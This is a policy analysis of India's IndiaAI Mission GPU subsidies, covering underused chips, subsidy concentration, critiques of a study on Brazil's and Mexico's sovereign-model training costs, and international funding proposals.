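By March 2026 IndiaAI had approved 190 projects, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). Government bodies had 78 of them, start-ups and small businesses 76, and academics and students 36.

The money was much more concentrated. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) finds that more than 85 per cent of the computing subsidy went to developers of Indian generative models. In mid-2025 Sarvam alone had 88 per cent of the subsidy. Most of the help therefore went to a handful of start-ups. Universities did somewhat better than their number of projects suggests, because the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay leads BharatGen, one of the subsidised model builders. Large companies, including Tata Communications and the Reliance group's Jio Platforms, benefit mainly by renting out the chips.

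By May 2026 IndiaAI had allocated ₹13.3 billion ($147 million) in subsidies, according to its *Number of Our Users*. That is five to seven times the value of the computing used for the first Apertus. But by February IndiaAI had received only ₹4 billion for all its work, or 3.9 per cent of its five-year budget, according to a parliamentary reply cited on the personal website veda.ng. Business Standard reports that the finance ministry responded to low spending by halving IndiaAI's next annual budget to ₹10 billion.

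### Chips without users

The Takshashila Institution, a think tank, counted just over 300 users in February 2026, with 15,114 GPUs in use. A letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers, which veda.ng cites from press reports, put the number in use at 7,418, out of 12,638 that IndiaAI had assigned to users and 33,099 that suppliers had committed. Takshashila may have counted chips that users had reserved but not yet used. On either count, most of the chips were idle.

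In mid-2025, two of the ten original suppliers, including Jio, had yet to install any GPUs, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also attributes the underuse to slow approvals and users' lack of money. A student who ran eight H100s for a week would owe about $1,370 after the subsidy, roughly half of India's yearly income per person.

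The problem persisted into October. In Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), an official says "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government plans to let suppliers sell time to foreign customers at commercial prices. It will also buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs and distribute it to applicants.

Ten thousand chips supply 438 million GPU-hours in five years. Those hours would cost ₹74 billion, or about 70 per cent of the mission's budget, at the ₹168 an hour bid for AMD's MI300X chip, and ₹25 billion at the ₹57 bid for Intel's weaker Gaudi 2. Long contracts should be cheaper than these hourly rates, but taxpayers rather than suppliers will now lose money when chips stand idle.

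The Takshashila Institution suggests giving users vouchers for any cloud service that meets open standards, and requiring them to publish the models and data they produce. This seems a better way to address a shortage of users than guaranteeing payment for more chips. The government would pay only for computing time users wanted, and they would not have to wait for a particular supplier.

### From computing to models

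Anyone can download a free model such as Apertus, but only one team can use a given hour of subsidised GPU time, and that team benefits first. A farmer benefits only if the team builds something useful and then publishes it or sells it at a price she can afford. But the government doesn't have to guess what the country needs. A team that knows a neglected language or a local crop disease can build a tool that no foreign company would bother to make.

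Several subsidised teams have finished models. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists two language models from Sarvam (30 billion and 105 billion weights), a speech model from Gnani AI, a video generator from Avataar AI and BharatGen's multilingual models. The list does not include the 120-billion-weight open model that Soket AI had promised in 2025, or Gan AI's 70-billion-weight speech model.

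Sarvam's two models are open, and NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, says they are the most accurate in Indian languages. But the scheme lets developers keep the intellectual property in what they build, so another company could charge for its model.

The public may get some income too. The government is set to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for its support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, compared with about $11 million for Sarvam's first subsidy.

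In November 2026 Sarvam announced that it would also run other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones, for customers. Critics asked why a company with subsidised chips was building a business on foreign models. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider this a fair question but put more of the blame on a policy that supports a few chosen companies without building an industry around them. Indian customers could still gain from having strong models on servers in India, and the revenue might help pay for Sarvam's next model.

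Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, would rather spend the money on data in India's many languages. He argues that computing gets cheaper without public help, while chips wear out and become obsolete. Rental prices do not always fall, however. Amazon raised its price for reserved H200 chips by 15 per cent in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. Unlike chips, a good collection of Bhojpuri or Santali speech would remain useful for decades, and any number of developers could train on it at once. With so many subsidised chips idle, his case for shifting money to data is strong.

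### Could Brazil or Mexico train its own model?

Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, estimated what it would cost Brazil or Mexico to train one large model. They assumed 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as DeepSeek used for its V3 model of 2024. They then compared Nvidia's H100 with its older A100, over 90 or 150 days of training. The number of chips comes from this formula:

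chips = total operations / (seconds of training × peak operations per second × 0.552)

The 0.552 allows for chips running below their peak speed. An H100 can perform up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the formula gives about 350 H100s for 90 days or 210 for 150 days. An A100 manages about a sixth of that speed. Malagon and colleagues priced an H100 at $33,000 and an A100 at $12,000, then added 30 per cent for other equipment and the cost of electricity:

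| Chip | 90 days | 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $13.9 million | $8.4 million |
| A100 | $32.6 million | $19.7 million |

The older chips cost more overall because the country would need over six times as many. Training the model over a longer period saves money because it requires fewer chips, so Malagon and colleagues recommend that governments treat training time as a policy choice. Electricity never costs more than $0.4 million.

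The estimates leave out staff, data, buildings and experiments. Brazil's 16 per cent import duty on chips also seems to be missing from the totals, which are nearly the same for both countries. The duty would add about $2 million to the cost of the 90-day H100 run.

A more serious problem is that the study overestimates how much work an H100 can do. Its formula implies a run of about 750,000 GPU-hours, but DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million for V3, and Apertus's training speed would give a similar figure. With that many hours, the H100 cost range would rise to about $31 million to $51 million, its upper end just under the $52 million cost ceiling Malagon and colleagues set for such a project. Renting 2.8 million GPU-hours at $2 to $3 each would cost only $6 million to $8 million. Buying makes sense if the country will keep the chips busy for years afterwards, and India's experience suggests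 that this is hard.

### Is a usable model still enough?

Malagon and colleagues distinguish frontier models from "strategically sufficient" ones, which are good enough for schools, legal work, public administration and local languages. They argue that a middle-income country needs only the second kind, which it should be able to audit and adapt to its own priorities.

For work with a fixed standard, this still holds in 2026. A model that translates a benefits form correctly doesn't get worse at it when a company releases a better model. The distinction is less helpful where people compete. A software company in São Paulo, for example, has to match rivals who use the newest models.

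The larger change is that a country can now download a usable model. Google's free Gemma 4 outperforms Apertus, although training Apertus took about twice as much computation as the study assumes. Buying enough chips to train a model therefore doesn't guarantee that people will prefer it to the free ones. For most public services, a government would do better to adapt a downloaded model, because this is much cheaper. Training from scratch is mainly worthwhile if the government needs to know exactly what went into the model, or wants its own experts to learn how to build one.

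### What international bodies offer

A country that can't pay for training or adaptation has to look for outside help. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, and in February 2026 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and computing in developing countries. If the fund spent everything on computing at $2.50 per GPU-hour, it could run about 27,000 GPUs for five years. But the $3 billion is a target for voluntary contributions, and the organisation Current AI has struggled to reach a similar fundraising target.

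India, Egypt and Kenya led a working group on access to AI resources for the same February summit. PIB's briefing lists affordable access and shared infrastructure among the group's goals but mentions no fund to pay for them.

The United Nations University study *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* examines what AI systems would need to be formally recognised as digital public goods under the international standard. It draws on interviews, a workshop and a survey of only 37 people, so its findings are more useful as a guide to practical problems than as a measure of opinion. Recognition could help a health ministry find a model with a suitable licence and safeguards, but it would not provide the money to run it. The study therefore also recommends a plan for access to computing that covers inference and adaptation as well as development.

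Two of the study's other recommendations would suit India's mission. One is to tie continued funding to regular reports on results, whereas Indian officials have mostly publicised the number of chips available. The other is to pay for local testing before a country adopts a model. According to the study, what benefits the public in one country may not do so in another. A medical chatbot that works well in English may give dangerous advice in Hausa, so a Hausa speaker has to check it.

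### Electricity, connections, skills and imported chips

Electricity is a small obstacle to training a mid-sized model. The largest set of chips in the Brazil and Mexico study would draw 1.5 megawatts. Malagon and colleagues consider that manageable in an industrial district, though anything above 1 megawatt may need extra permits and equipment.

Running a model for India's whole population of about 1.45 billion would take nearly 1.2 million chips at the rate that Public AI estimated for Geneva, some 30 times as many as the IndiaAI Mission offers. With cooling, they would draw about a gigawatt, roughly 70 per cent of the capacity of all India's data centres in 2025. The government expects data centres' power demand to reach 13.56 gigawatts, according to *India's Data Centre Capacity Soars 4x to 1,500 MW, Fueling AI Boom*, so a public chatbot would have to compete with commercial users for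 electricity.

PIB says 5G covers 85 per cent of India's population, which leaves more than 200 million people without it. Many people within range can't afford a suitable phone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that one in ten people worldwide lives on less than $3 a day. A $20 monthly AI subscription would take more than a fifth of their income. For people who have a phone but can't read well, a finished service is much more useful than cheap chips. India's Bhashini platform, which translates and handles speech in more than 36 languages, had 1.2 million downloads by February 2026.

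Training people takes longer than building data centres. The IndiaAI Mission aims to support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, but PIB reports that only a little over 200 students had received fellowships by July 2025. By March 2026 the mission had opened 27 AI laboratories in smaller cities and approved similar ones at 543 more colleges. These students and laboratories could eventually do more to put the idle chips to use than a lower price would.

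India still has to import those chips. Its suppliers offer a choice of designs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, but all five companies are American and need US permission to export their most advanced chips. NeGD, a government agency, acknowledges in *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". Tata is building a large chip factory in Gujarat, but it will make older types of chip that are unsuitable for training large models. If the US banned exports, the chips already in Indian data centres would keep running open models for several years, but the newest models would come to need hardware that India could no longer buy.
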